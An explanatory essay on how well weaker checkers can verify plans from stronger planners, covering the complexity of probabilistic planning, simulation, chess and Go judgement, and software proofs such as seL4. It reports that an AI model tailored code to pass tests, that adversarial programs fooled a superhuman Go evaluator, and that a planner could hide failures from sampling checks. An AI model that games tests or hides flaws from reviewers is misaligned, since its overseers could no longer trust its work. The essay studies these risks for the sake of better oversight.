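| After the first dig | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| After the second dig | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| After building | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/8 |

The chance of a castle is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A plan can also include branches. "Dig until there is a moat, but at most three times, then build" produces a moat with probability 7/8 before building starts, so it succeeds with probability 7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 0.46875. It also takes less digging, 1.75 digs on average, because the builder stops once there is a moat.

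Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of columns in such a table. A model with 100 facts has 2^100 states, or about 10^30, and no computer could store the table. The model itself may still fit on a few pages, because it only has to include the effect of each action on each fact. In a similar example from Rintanen, nine toy blocks can be arranged in nearly 4.6 million ways, but the number of possible moves grows only with the cube of the number of blocks.

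Even a clever checker probably can't avoid the table in every case, because checking a one-step plan can already involve a large counting problem. As noted earlier, two of the eight possible assignments meet all three of the conditions "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c". If an action sets a, b and c by tossing coins, and the plan succeeds when all three conditions hold, the plan's chance of success is 2/8. With 100 statements, checking whether the plan succeeds more than half the time means checking whether most of the about 10^30 assignments satisfy the formula.

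Questions of this kind make up the class PP. A question belongs to PP if some fast procedure that tosses coins accepts on more than half of the possible sequences of tosses when the answer is "yes", and on no more than half when it is "no". An NP question is about whether at least one candidate passes a quick test, while a PP question can be about whether most of them do. Littman and colleagues proved that when a model uses variables like these, evaluating a step-by-step plan is PP-complete. PP contains all of NP, so checking a plan exactly under uncertainty is at least as hard as finding a short plan when there is no uncertainty.

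Under uncertainty, checking a plan is no longer easy, but finding one is probably harder still. Finding a plan is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems where a checker could quickly confirm a "yes" answer if it could solve any PP problem instantly. The planner has to guess a plan and then solve a PP problem to find out whether the guess is good enough.

### Why the number of states matters

Littman and colleagues compared several kinds of plan, in models that list every state and in models that use variables. Each entry below is the complexity class for which the problem is complete.

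| Kind of plan | States listed: checking | States listed: finding | Variables: checking | Variables: finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Branches, no loops | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Loops allowed | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Order left open, average over the orders | PP | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Order left open, worst order counts | co-NP | NP | co-NP^PP | NP^PP |

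PL is a class within P whose problems computers can solve especially fast by splitting the work among many processors. For plans with a fixed or branching sequence of steps, the two halves of the table differ because of the number of states. The standard method for evaluating a plan pairs each step with each state and computes how probability flows from pair to pair. A plan with ten steps and a model with 1,000 states give 10,000 pairs. If the model lists its states, the number of pairs can't be much larger than the model, and the computation is quick relative to the model's length. If the model instead uses 100 variables, the same ten-step plan needs about 10^31 pairs.

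Rintanen explains that in the worst case, a problem takes about the same amount of computation whether its description is short or long, and that the amount only looks larger next to a short description. Writing out all the states therefore doesn't make a plan easier to check. The classes measure computation against the length of the model, and people have to write short models because a list of 10^30 states would be too long to store.

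The size of the plan matters too. With the states listed and no limit on the plan's size, finding the best plan also takes polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-complete when the plan has to be small compared with the model, so that it must use the same action in many different states. If a reviewer insists on a short plan, checking may become easier, but planning gets harder.

These are worst-case results. No method is fast for every model unless some of these classes are equal, but a particular model may have structure that makes it easy, as the independent valves do. Nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP do provide new evidence about counting. They concern the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs, and computing it is a standard example of the kind of counting that underlies PP. Aaronson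 explains that the proofs show that circuits which only add and multiply need more than a polynomial number of operations to compute the permanent. Ordinary programs can also manipulate individual bits, so they might still be faster. Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. His estimate had fallen from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow the satisfiability problem must be. "Hard" in this section therefore means that a polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist, which is weaker than claiming that every method takes exponential time.

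### Loops and open orders

A plan with a loop repeats some steps until a condition holds. The plan "add one until every digit is 1" fits on one line, but with 50 binary digits it takes about 10^15 steps. Littman and colleagues proved that when the model uses variables, evaluating plans with loops is PSPACE-complete, even if the model contains only one action and that action's result is certain. In their proof, the action carries out one step of a computer program with limited memory, and the plan repeats it until the program accepts its input. Checking the plan therefore means predicting whether the program will ever accept.

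Plan existence for looping plans is PSPACE-complete as well. In the model from the proof there is only one action to repeat, so either the one-step loop works or no plan does, and finding a plan amounts to checking that loop. This classification therefore shows no gap between finding and checking looping plans. Problems in the same class can differ a lot in the effort they need, so finding a plan could still take a million times longer than checking it in practice.

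Operating rules for a dam often contain loops, such as "whenever the reservoir passes this level, release water until it falls below that one". If the reviewers ask only about the first 50 years of monthly decisions, the planner can write out all 600 rounds instead of using an endless loop, which puts the check back in PP. But the check then doesn't cover anything that happens after year 50.

Leaving the order of steps open can also make a plan harder to check. Littman and colleagues give a sand-castle plan with three digs and two builds, in which at least two digs must come before each build. Two sequences fit:

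- "Dig, dig, dig, build, build" succeeds with probability 0.656.
- "Dig, dig, build, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.672, because the last dig may replace a moat that collapsed during the first attempt at building.

If a plan's steps can be done in any order, five steps allow only 120 sequences, but ten allow more than 3.6 million. When the states are listed and the plan's value is the average over all permitted orders, checking a plan is PP-complete and finding one is NP-complete, so checking appears to be harder. This is because a planner who needs just one good plan can choose one with a fixed order, which is easy to evaluate, while a checker has to evaluate whatever plan arrives. A reviewer can avoid this problem by sending the plan back and asking for a fixed order.

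The theory also includes a much larger gap, where checking a plan is easier than making one. Suppose nobody can observe anything while the plan is running, and the plan can be any length. Rintanen notes that no algorithm can then determine in every case whether there is a plan that succeeds with at least a given probability, such as 0.9. Making a plan longer may keep raising its chances, and the target probability doesn't limit how long a plan might need to be. But a computer can work out the success probability of any particular list of steps, given enough time.

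### Estimating the chance of success by simulation

All these results for probabilistic plans concern exact answers, such as whether the chance of success is above 0.9. A reviewer can usually accept an estimate, which takes far less computation. Littman and colleagues point out that it is easy to simulate one step of a plan. The computer tosses a weighted coin for each fact in turn, so a model with 100 facts needs about 100 tosses per step, even though it has about 10^30 states. Each simulation of the whole plan ends in success or failure, and the share of successes over many runs is an estimate of the plan's chance of success.

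Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the number of runs required. With N independent runs, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). To keep the error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, this bound must be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.01, so N must be at least ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. At one second per run, that takes about five hours on one processor. Keeping the error below 0.1 would take only 185 runs, and keeping it below 0.001 would take 1.8 million.

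The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so about 18,400 runs are enough for the beach with four states and for a model with 10^30 states. That many runs would also be enough to rank the two sand-castle plans correctly, with at least 90% confidence, because the plans' chances of success differ by 0.031.

This doesn't contradict the proof that exact evaluation is PP-complete. If just one more than half of the assignments to 100 statements satisfy a formula, the matching one-step plan succeeds with a probability of 0.5 plus about 10^−30. Telling this apart from exactly 0.5 would take roughly 10^60 runs, and hardly anyone approving a plan needs to make that distinction.

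Simulation makes it easy again to check a plan, but not to find one. A planner can use it to score each candidate, but there may still be far too many candidates to try, and even classical planning, which has no uncertainty, is NP-complete. Littman and colleagues note that simulation isn't known to lower the worst-case difficulty of probabilistic planning. So for plans whose runs finish in a reasonable time, simulation restores much of the gap in difficulty that uncertainty seemed to remove.

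The checker should use new runs, drawn after the planner has committed to a plan. Otherwise, the planner could try a million plans on the same 18,400 runs and submit the one with the best score, and some of that score would probably be luck.

Sampling also has two conditions that are harder to meet. One is that the outcome of interest must not be very rare. If a plan makes the dam collapse once in 100,000 runs, there is an 83% chance that 18,400 runs won't include a collapse. The resulting estimate of zero would be well within 0.01 of the true probability, but it would miss a serious danger to the people downstream. For the same reason, sampling can't show that a plan works from every possible start. If just one of the billion valve positions leads to failure, 18,400 random starts have about a 1 in 58,000 chance of including it, and a planner could deliberately hide a failure there.

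The simulator must also be right. Suppose the waves on the real beach are stronger than in the model, so that building behind a moat succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. "Dig, dig, build" then works with probability 3/4 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 1/4, or about 0.29. More runs would only bring the estimate closer to 0.4375, the plan's chance of success in the model. An exact evaluation would also give 0.4375, since plan evaluation takes the model as given and cannot show whether it is true.

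## Judging a plan by reading it, with evidence from chess and Go

When nobody has a model good enough to simulate a plan, people have to judge it by reading it. Chess and Go show how well this works when the plan's author is much better than the reader. Programs have played both games better than any human for years, and some of their moves have puzzled the best human players. A strong move usually begins a plan, so judging whether the move is good means checking that plan.

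Most real plans should be harder to judge than moves in chess and Go. Players of these games see the whole board, know all the rules and agree on what counts as winning. Anyone who doubts a move can set up the position again and play on from it as often as they like.

### Telling who is ahead

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that any game worth watching must let most of its audience see who is ahead. Football fans can look at the scoreboard, and chess fans can count the pieces and look at their positions, though Leike adds that judging a chess position well can be difficult. But popular games are a biased sample, because people stop watching games they can't follow, while nobody selects plans for river basins by how easy they are to follow.

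For *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024), Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul asked 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon to evaluate 20 positions from past games. The players had to say which side was ahead and whether its lead was slight (worth 0.7 of a pawn) or large (worth 2.4 pawns). With four possible answers, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The stronger half of the players were right 41.8% of the time and the weaker half 31.2%. An International Master, the rank below grandmaster, scored 75%.

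Players got no credit for picking the right side but the wrong size of lead, so these figures probably understate how often they knew who was ahead. They also had less than a minute per position. Still, they were tournament players, and deciding whether a particular move is good can take finer judgement than estimating the score.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where human tradition strongly advised against playing so early. Professional commentators first assumed it was a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo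 months earlier, thought the move was odd. He then kept calling it beautiful, according to The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016).

Part of AlphaGo had learned from human games to predict what people would play, and it put the chance of a human player choosing the move at one in ten thousand. But AlphaGo's search, which also drew on millions of games against itself, rated the move highly, so AlphaGo played it. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says that the move went against all conventional teaching. A checker who asked only whether it resembled good human play would have rejected it.

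AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. The win is weak evidence for move 37, because a game has many other moves. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, quotes the professional Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes he made when short of time. One of the match's interviewees told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard in Go to decide which moves are decisive. The better evidence is that experts changed their minds after studying the move. Another professional, Song Taegon, said after the fourth game that people had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad.

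AlphaGo played other strange moves in the same match. In the fourth game Lee found a brilliant move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake that cost it the game. In the fifth, the commentator Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a similar mistake, but Google suggested that an early move of that kind might have been creative and effective. Redmond also found it hard to tell when AlphaGo was ahead. So commentators saw one odd move that was excellent, one that was a blunder and one that they couldn't classify even after the game. A move's oddness gave them a reason to look more closely, but they couldn't judge from it whether the move was good.

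### Combinations and quiet moves

Some surprising moves are easy to confirm. In a chess combination, a player forces the opponent's replies, often by giving up a piece. Suppose a player sacrifices the queen, and the opponent has only two legal replies on each of the three turns before checkmate. That makes at most eight lines of play. A club player who would never have thought of the sacrifice can check all eight in a few minutes, so the list of lines serves as a certificate that the sacrifice works.

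A positional move improves a player's prospects without forcing anything. If its benefit appears fifty moves later in a game of Go, the opponent has about 25 turns before then. With roughly 200 legal replies at each turn, there are 200^25, or about 3 × 10^57, lines of play to check, even if the planner supplies its own answer to every reply. Players judge such moves from experience of similar positions instead of checking every line. That experience comes mostly from games between people, so it is least reliable for moves that only a much stronger player would find.

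People can recognise a strong positional move if they already know the ideas behind it. *Some questions after move 37*, a blog post from 2016, contrasts AlphaGo's move with one that the chess computer Deep Blue played against Garry Kasparov. Kasparov immediately saw Deep Blue's move as the logical choice of a good human player, and suspected that a human had made it. No observer could calculate far enough ahead to see the purpose of AlphaGo's move.

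There are also cases in between. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position shown to a grandmaster, who moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further and retreated to the grandmaster's square only after a black pawn attacked it. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. If the pawn hasn't moved, White loses after the same sacrifice. After seeing the program's lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". A few lines were enough to explain the purpose of the detour, though they didn't cover everything Black might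 do.

### Teaching world champions

Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn such ideas in general. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines it preferred from lines it considered and rejected. Then they used example positions to try to teach each pattern to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and discarded patterns that didn't help it. They also discarded patterns that human games could account for just as well as AlphaZero's games could.

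Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They first tried some puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's best lines for those puzzles with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. One went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while another barely improved, from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

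World champions missed three-quarters of these moves at first, and about half after a short course of examples. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that studied other positions, so some of the gain may come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect strange moves.

It is also mostly a test of finding moves. The grandmasters praised many of AlphaZero's ideas once they saw them, but the experimenters didn't mix in bad lines that merely looked deep, so we can't tell whether the grandmasters would have praised those too. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that in the last round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose something else. They considered the right plan and rejected it, possibly because they were used to other strategies.

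With more time, whole professions may learn from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's preferred move. By this measure, the quality of human play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's match and the release of similar programs. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. New moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the quality index before 2016, but only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

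Memorising the programs' favourite moves doesn't fully explain this. Quality also rose among the 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in positions later in the game that the players had almost certainly never seen. The study compares years before and after 2016, so something else could have contributed, and it uses KataGo to score players who probably studied with similar programs. But it suggests that a checker's knowledge can grow. The professionals had years of practice and programs that would evaluate any position, both of which an approving body lacks when it first sees an unfamiliar plan.

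### Choosing between advisers

A weak reader can ask stronger players for advice, but some of them may want the plan to fail. Yudkowsky suggested a test of this, and volunteers then played "deception chess". In this game, a player faces a stronger computer opponent with help from three human advisers who are stronger than the computer. One adviser wants the player to win, while the other two secretly want the player to lose.

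The player won the first game but afterwards gave a 70% probability that one of the liars had been the honest adviser. Both liars had suggested mostly good moves early on to gain trust, and one of them talked the player out of a queen move that the honest adviser had wrongly recommended. Later the honest adviser proposed a pawn advance to reach a simple winning endgame, but the player rejected it because the sacrifice it involved looked suspicious.

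The second player was new to chess and lost. Near the end, with time running out, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but the player captured the rook, and the opponent took the player's queen. The player could have foreseen this by looking one move ahead. The player said afterwards that they had been sure the honest adviser was lying.

Two games are too few to show how often liars succeed. The organiser noticed that the advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead with the beginner. Otherwise they had to appeal to general strategy, where the honest adviser found it harder to justify good suggestions. If a larger skill gap usually has this effect, honest advisers can't use their best evidence with the weaker checkers who most need it.

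### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

One way to measure judgement is to compare how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. The gap between the two rates would be 100 percentage points for a perfect checker and zero for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. In an experiment on AI advice outside games, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people using one interface accepted 67.8% of correct advice and 56.2% of incorrect advice. With another interface, the figures were 77.4% and 64.6%. The second interface made people more willing to accept advice, but the gap stayed at about 12 percentage points.

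PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who consulted a chatbot on reasoning puzzles followed its correct answers over 90% of the time and its incorrect ones about 80% of the time.

The Lebanese chess players made the opposite error. Bouacida and colleagues showed them an adviser's answers and let them revise their own. Players who knew that the International Master disagreed with them still kept their own answer about half the time. Copying all the master's answers would have scored 75%, but the stronger half of the players reached only 50.8% after seeing them, and the weaker half 42.5%. Other answers were shown without saying whether they came from the master or from a casual player who was usually wrong. In those cases, the study found no evidence that the players could tell good advice from bad. Knowing the adviser's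 record helped them more than examining the advice.

Accepting a correct move can also lead a player to play worse afterwards. Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2025) had about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, play full games with different kinds of computer help. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, players who were shown the best move at critical moments did better on that move but worse on the moves that followed. Players who were only alerted that a moment was critical did better on both. One participant admitted to having "just trusted" the suggested moves without calculating.

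Chess engines also rate a move by assuming that perfect moves will follow it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the recommended sequences are often too hard for most players to carry out. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) suggests instead choosing moves by how well the person is likely to continue after them. Similarly, a plan can be the best one for its author and still be wrong for the people who will carry it out. A body approving a dam can usefully ask whether the plan would still work if the dam's operators made ordinary mistakes.

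### Blunders that amateurs can see

Sometimes a much weaker player is right and the program is wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won over 97% of its games against a version of KataGo stronger than any human, yet amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo doesn't detect in time. Letting KataGo examine ten million positions per move lowered the attacker's win rate only to 72%. Human experts learned the trick and, without computer help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

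Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new version resisted the original attacker, but a retrained one won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move.
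- They built a strong Go program on a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too.

People have little trouble with any of these variations. Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the ring attack. A novice who knows about the attack could therefore reject some moves that a superhuman planner would approve, which is evidence that a weaker checker can be useful.

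However, a computer found this weakness by playing a great many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and nobody found it just by reading the program's moves. That search took much less computation than building KataGo, so finding a planner's mistakes can take less work than making the planner. But it required running the planner again and again and seeing who won each time.

Automated reviewers could also be vulnerable to this kind of attack. KataGo chooses moves by judging positions, so it checks as well as plans. A program that most amateurs can beat steered it into positions that it misjudged. Leike cites such exploits in his exception for work designed to mislead. An author who can submit unlimited drafts to an AI reviewer could search for a bad plan that it approves.

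### From the board to the dam

People reading a plan for a river basin face difficulties that chess players don't. They may not know how much silt the river carries or what the government upstream intends, and they may disagree about whether cheaper electricity is worth the loss of a fishery. They can't restore the valley and try another dam. They also have no equivalent of KataGo to estimate, years later, how much better the alternatives would have been. If tournament players struggle to judge a position that is entirely visible, we shouldn't expect a reader to judge a subtle long-term plan from the text alone.

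The approving body has other advantages, though. A chess player has to move before the clock runs out, and the beginner in the second deception game blundered partly for that reason. Officials can often take another year, bring in hydrologists who didn't work on the plan, ask for a plainer plan, or keep the river as it is. A chess player also faces an opponent who looks for the weakest point in a plan and attacks it, while a river plan has no such opponent unless landowners or neighbouring countries act as one. Mistakes in a real plan therefore sometimes do less harm than mistakes against a strong opponent, and people may have time to correct them.

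These advantages help most when they give the checker evidence beyond the text. More readers help little if they all share the same mistaken tradition, as the professionals watching move 37 did at first. A delay helps if new evidence arrives in the meantime. Experiments can test effects that appear quickly. For example, the operators could try a new rule for releasing water for one season and count the fish downstream. One season's results would reveal very little about the silt in the delta in 2060, which, like the benefit of a positional move, takes much longer to appear.

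## Checking software with specifications, tests and proofs

A program is a plan for a computer, and it should be one of the easiest plans to check. The text contains every step, a checker can run it a million times, and a failed trial usually does no harm. The dam needs programs, such as one that controls when the floodgates open. Before approving it, officials can have someone read the code, run tests, or ask for a proof that the program meets its specification, which is an explicit statement of what the program must do or must never do.

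### Reading the code

One flaw can make a program unsafe, so an author can do harm by hiding a flaw in a single place, while a reader has to check the whole program to rule flaws out. A flaw may also come from two distant lines that are incompatible, and a program with 10,000 lines has nearly 50 million pairs of lines, too many to compare.

*seL4* (2009) describes a flaw like this in part of an operating system written by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues. The hardware that reports which device needs attention returns 255 if none does. Most of their code checked for 255, but in one place it checked for 0. Both checks look normal, and a reader would notice the mistake only by remembering what the hardware returns.

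Reading is even less reliable when the author is dishonest. In 2024 a contributor added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after spending about two years gaining the maintainers' trust. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data, which a reader of the source code was unlikely to check. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should have.

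### Running tests

Freund could find the backdoor because he was running the software. But tests cover only the cases that someone tries. If a function divides one whole number by another, and each number has 64 binary digits, then each input has 2^64 possible values and there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all.

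With 64 binary digits, a computer usually stores whole numbers from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1. Dividing −2^63 by −1 should give 2^63, which is one more than the largest number it can store. On ordinary Intel processors, this crashes the program. Apart from division by zero, this is the only division that fails among the 2^128 possible pairs of numbers, and a billion random tests have about a 1 in 3 × 10^29 chance of including it.

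Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs. A single test that divides 7 by 2 runs every line of this function, so it gives 100% coverage but misses the crash. An experienced tester would try the largest and smallest numbers and find the crash at once. Tests are good at finding faults that are common or that people know to look for.

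Random tests can also estimate how often a program fails, just as simulated runs can estimate a plan's chance of success. If users' inputs were random, nobody would ever enter the pair of numbers that crashes the division, but an attacker who knows about the crash can enter that pair deliberately.

The program's author may also tailor the program to the tests. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the expected answers to particular tests without solving the general problem. Reviewers can guard against this by keeping some tests secret, but the secret tests add little to the share of the 2^128 cases covered.

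### What no method can do for every program

A proof can cover all 2^128 cases at once. But Turing's 1936 result about halting shows that no program can always either prove another program correct or find its flaw.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D is run on its own text, it therefore runs forever if H predicts that it stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

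Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program ever outputs the command "open all gates" could also be used to solve the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then outputs the command. The new program outputs the command exactly when P stops, so the checker's answer would show whether P stops.

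These theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer about every possible program, but an approving body can still use a method that sometimes answers "don't know" and reject any program that gets this answer. People can also still prove things about a particular program, for example that a loop counting down from ten to zero stops. Some programming languages require the number of times a loop will run to be fixed in advance, so no program in such a language can run forever. This restriction excludes some useful programs, but probably not the ones a floodgate controller needs.

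The theorems concern computers with unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has only finitely many states. This limit rarely helps in practice, because a device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Writing the program so that it is easy to prove correct is more useful.

### The seL4 kernel

Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. The team kept most device drivers out of the kernel, let it respond to interruptions only at a few chosen points, and avoided features of the programming language C that complicate proofs.

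They then wrote three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does, the executable specification adds how the kernel does it, and the C code is translated into the instructions the processor runs. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one allows. So the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, whatever calls other programs make to it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

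| | Lines | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | about 4 person-months |
| Prototype in the language Haskell | 5,700 | about 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 | about 2 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for seL4, estimates that the proof would make a stack of paper half a metre high. Nobody has to read it, because software checks it. But writing the proof took about 20 person-years, roughly nine times the 2.2 person-years spent on the prototype and the C code. About nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take six person-years, which is still nearly three times the work of writing the kernel. So without a ready-made proof, establishing that seL4 is correct was much harder than writing it.

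The proof of the C code uncovered 144 defects, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another type of processor. Most of the 144 came from typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

Changing the program can also require a lot of work on the proof. Klein and colleagues added a command that ran a short sequence of existing ones, and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Another change involved less than 5% of the code but invalidated facts that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

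### What the proof takes for granted

The 2009 proof assumes that the C compiler, the 600 lines of assembly code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware all work correctly. It also leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. A compiler translates C into the binary code the processor runs. According to the blog microkerneldude, the compiler could have reintroduced security holes if it was faulty or if its developers understood the rules of C differently from the kernel's developers. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report a further proof that the binary code matches the C code, which removes this risk.

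A proof about software still assumes that the hardware works correctly. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip could electrically disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits there, allowing a program to change data it had no permission to touch. A kernel proof can't rule this out if it assumes that memory keeps whatever the processor last wrote there.

A simpler program failed because its proof, though otherwise sound, assumed that numbers have no upper limit. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the entry, and repeating. In the 1980s Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct in a well-known book on programming. His program finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. If the ends are at positions 1.5 billion and 2 billion, the sum is 3.5 billion, but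 a 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The stored sum therefore becomes negative, and the program looks for an entry that doesn't exist. Joshua Bloch, who had made the same mistake in Java's standard library, wrote in 2006 that it had gone unnoticed there for about nine years.

Machine-checked proofs have similar weak points. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that had such proofs and were designed to coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs in the specifications, the proof tools, and the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the network and disks. The proofs had evidently worked for the parts they covered, but a buyer told only that the systems were "verified" would have expected fewer bugs.

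### Writing the specification

Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and we specify that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does. We also have to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of customers sorted by age, we would then have to decide how to order customers of the same age.

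Even so, the specification for sorting is much shorter than a fast sorting program, because it is easier to state what "sorted" means than how to sort quickly. Tax software, however, has to follow the tax law with all its exceptions, and a precise statement of those rules would be about as long as the program. The floodgate controller is probably somewhere in between. "Open the gates when the reservoir is above 120 metres" fits on one line, but somebody has to decide what the controller should do if two sensors disagree, if a crew is working below the gates, or if the town downstream is already flooding. These decisions are a large part of programming, and writing a specification first doesn't avoid them.

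seL4's abstract specification took twice as long to write as its C code. This comparison exaggerates the effort of writing the specification, since the C code was largely a translation of a prototype that had taken two person-years. The specification took about 15% as long as the prototype and C code combined, which took 2.2 person-years. While proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of the changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design.

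A specification may also deliberately leave things open. The abstract specification of seL4 allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, or to do nothing for the moment. A kernel that always did nothing would satisfy that clause. The executable specification does set an order of priority, and the real seL4 follows it. But someone who knew only that the kernel meets its abstract specification couldn't conclude that urgent tasks run first.

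A proof that leaves out a requirement can miss a security flaw, as happened with Wi-Fi. In 2005 researchers proved that the messages a device exchanges to join a protected network keep the encryption key secret and confirm that both sides are who they claim to be. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens nevertheless found a way to read some of the traffic by tricking a device into installing a key it was already using. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. Both proved properties still held, as the attacker never learned the key, but the proof hadn't covered the requirement that a device install each key only once.

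### How far AI can write the proofs

People wrote most of seL4's proof by hand, but AI systems can now produce far longer proofs. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines, some 85 times as many as seL4's, though lines in different proof languages aren't directly comparable. Some of this ability should carry over to software, because the statement that a program meets its specification is also a theorem.

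It is less clear how well proof works for large programs already in use, which developers seldom designed to be easy to prove correct. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme page from the British government research funder ARIA, announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says it is funding them because AI agents now write software much faster than people can, and the ability to verify it hasn't kept up.

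Proof writing is the kind of easily checked task that Wei expects AI to master. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy, and warns that AI progress on other work may not have sped up as much. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites a similar guess by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that agents may do unusually well on a set of programming tasks called MirrorCode because each task has a precise specification that a computer can check. Another possible reason METR mentioned is that developers may already train their models on similar tasks.

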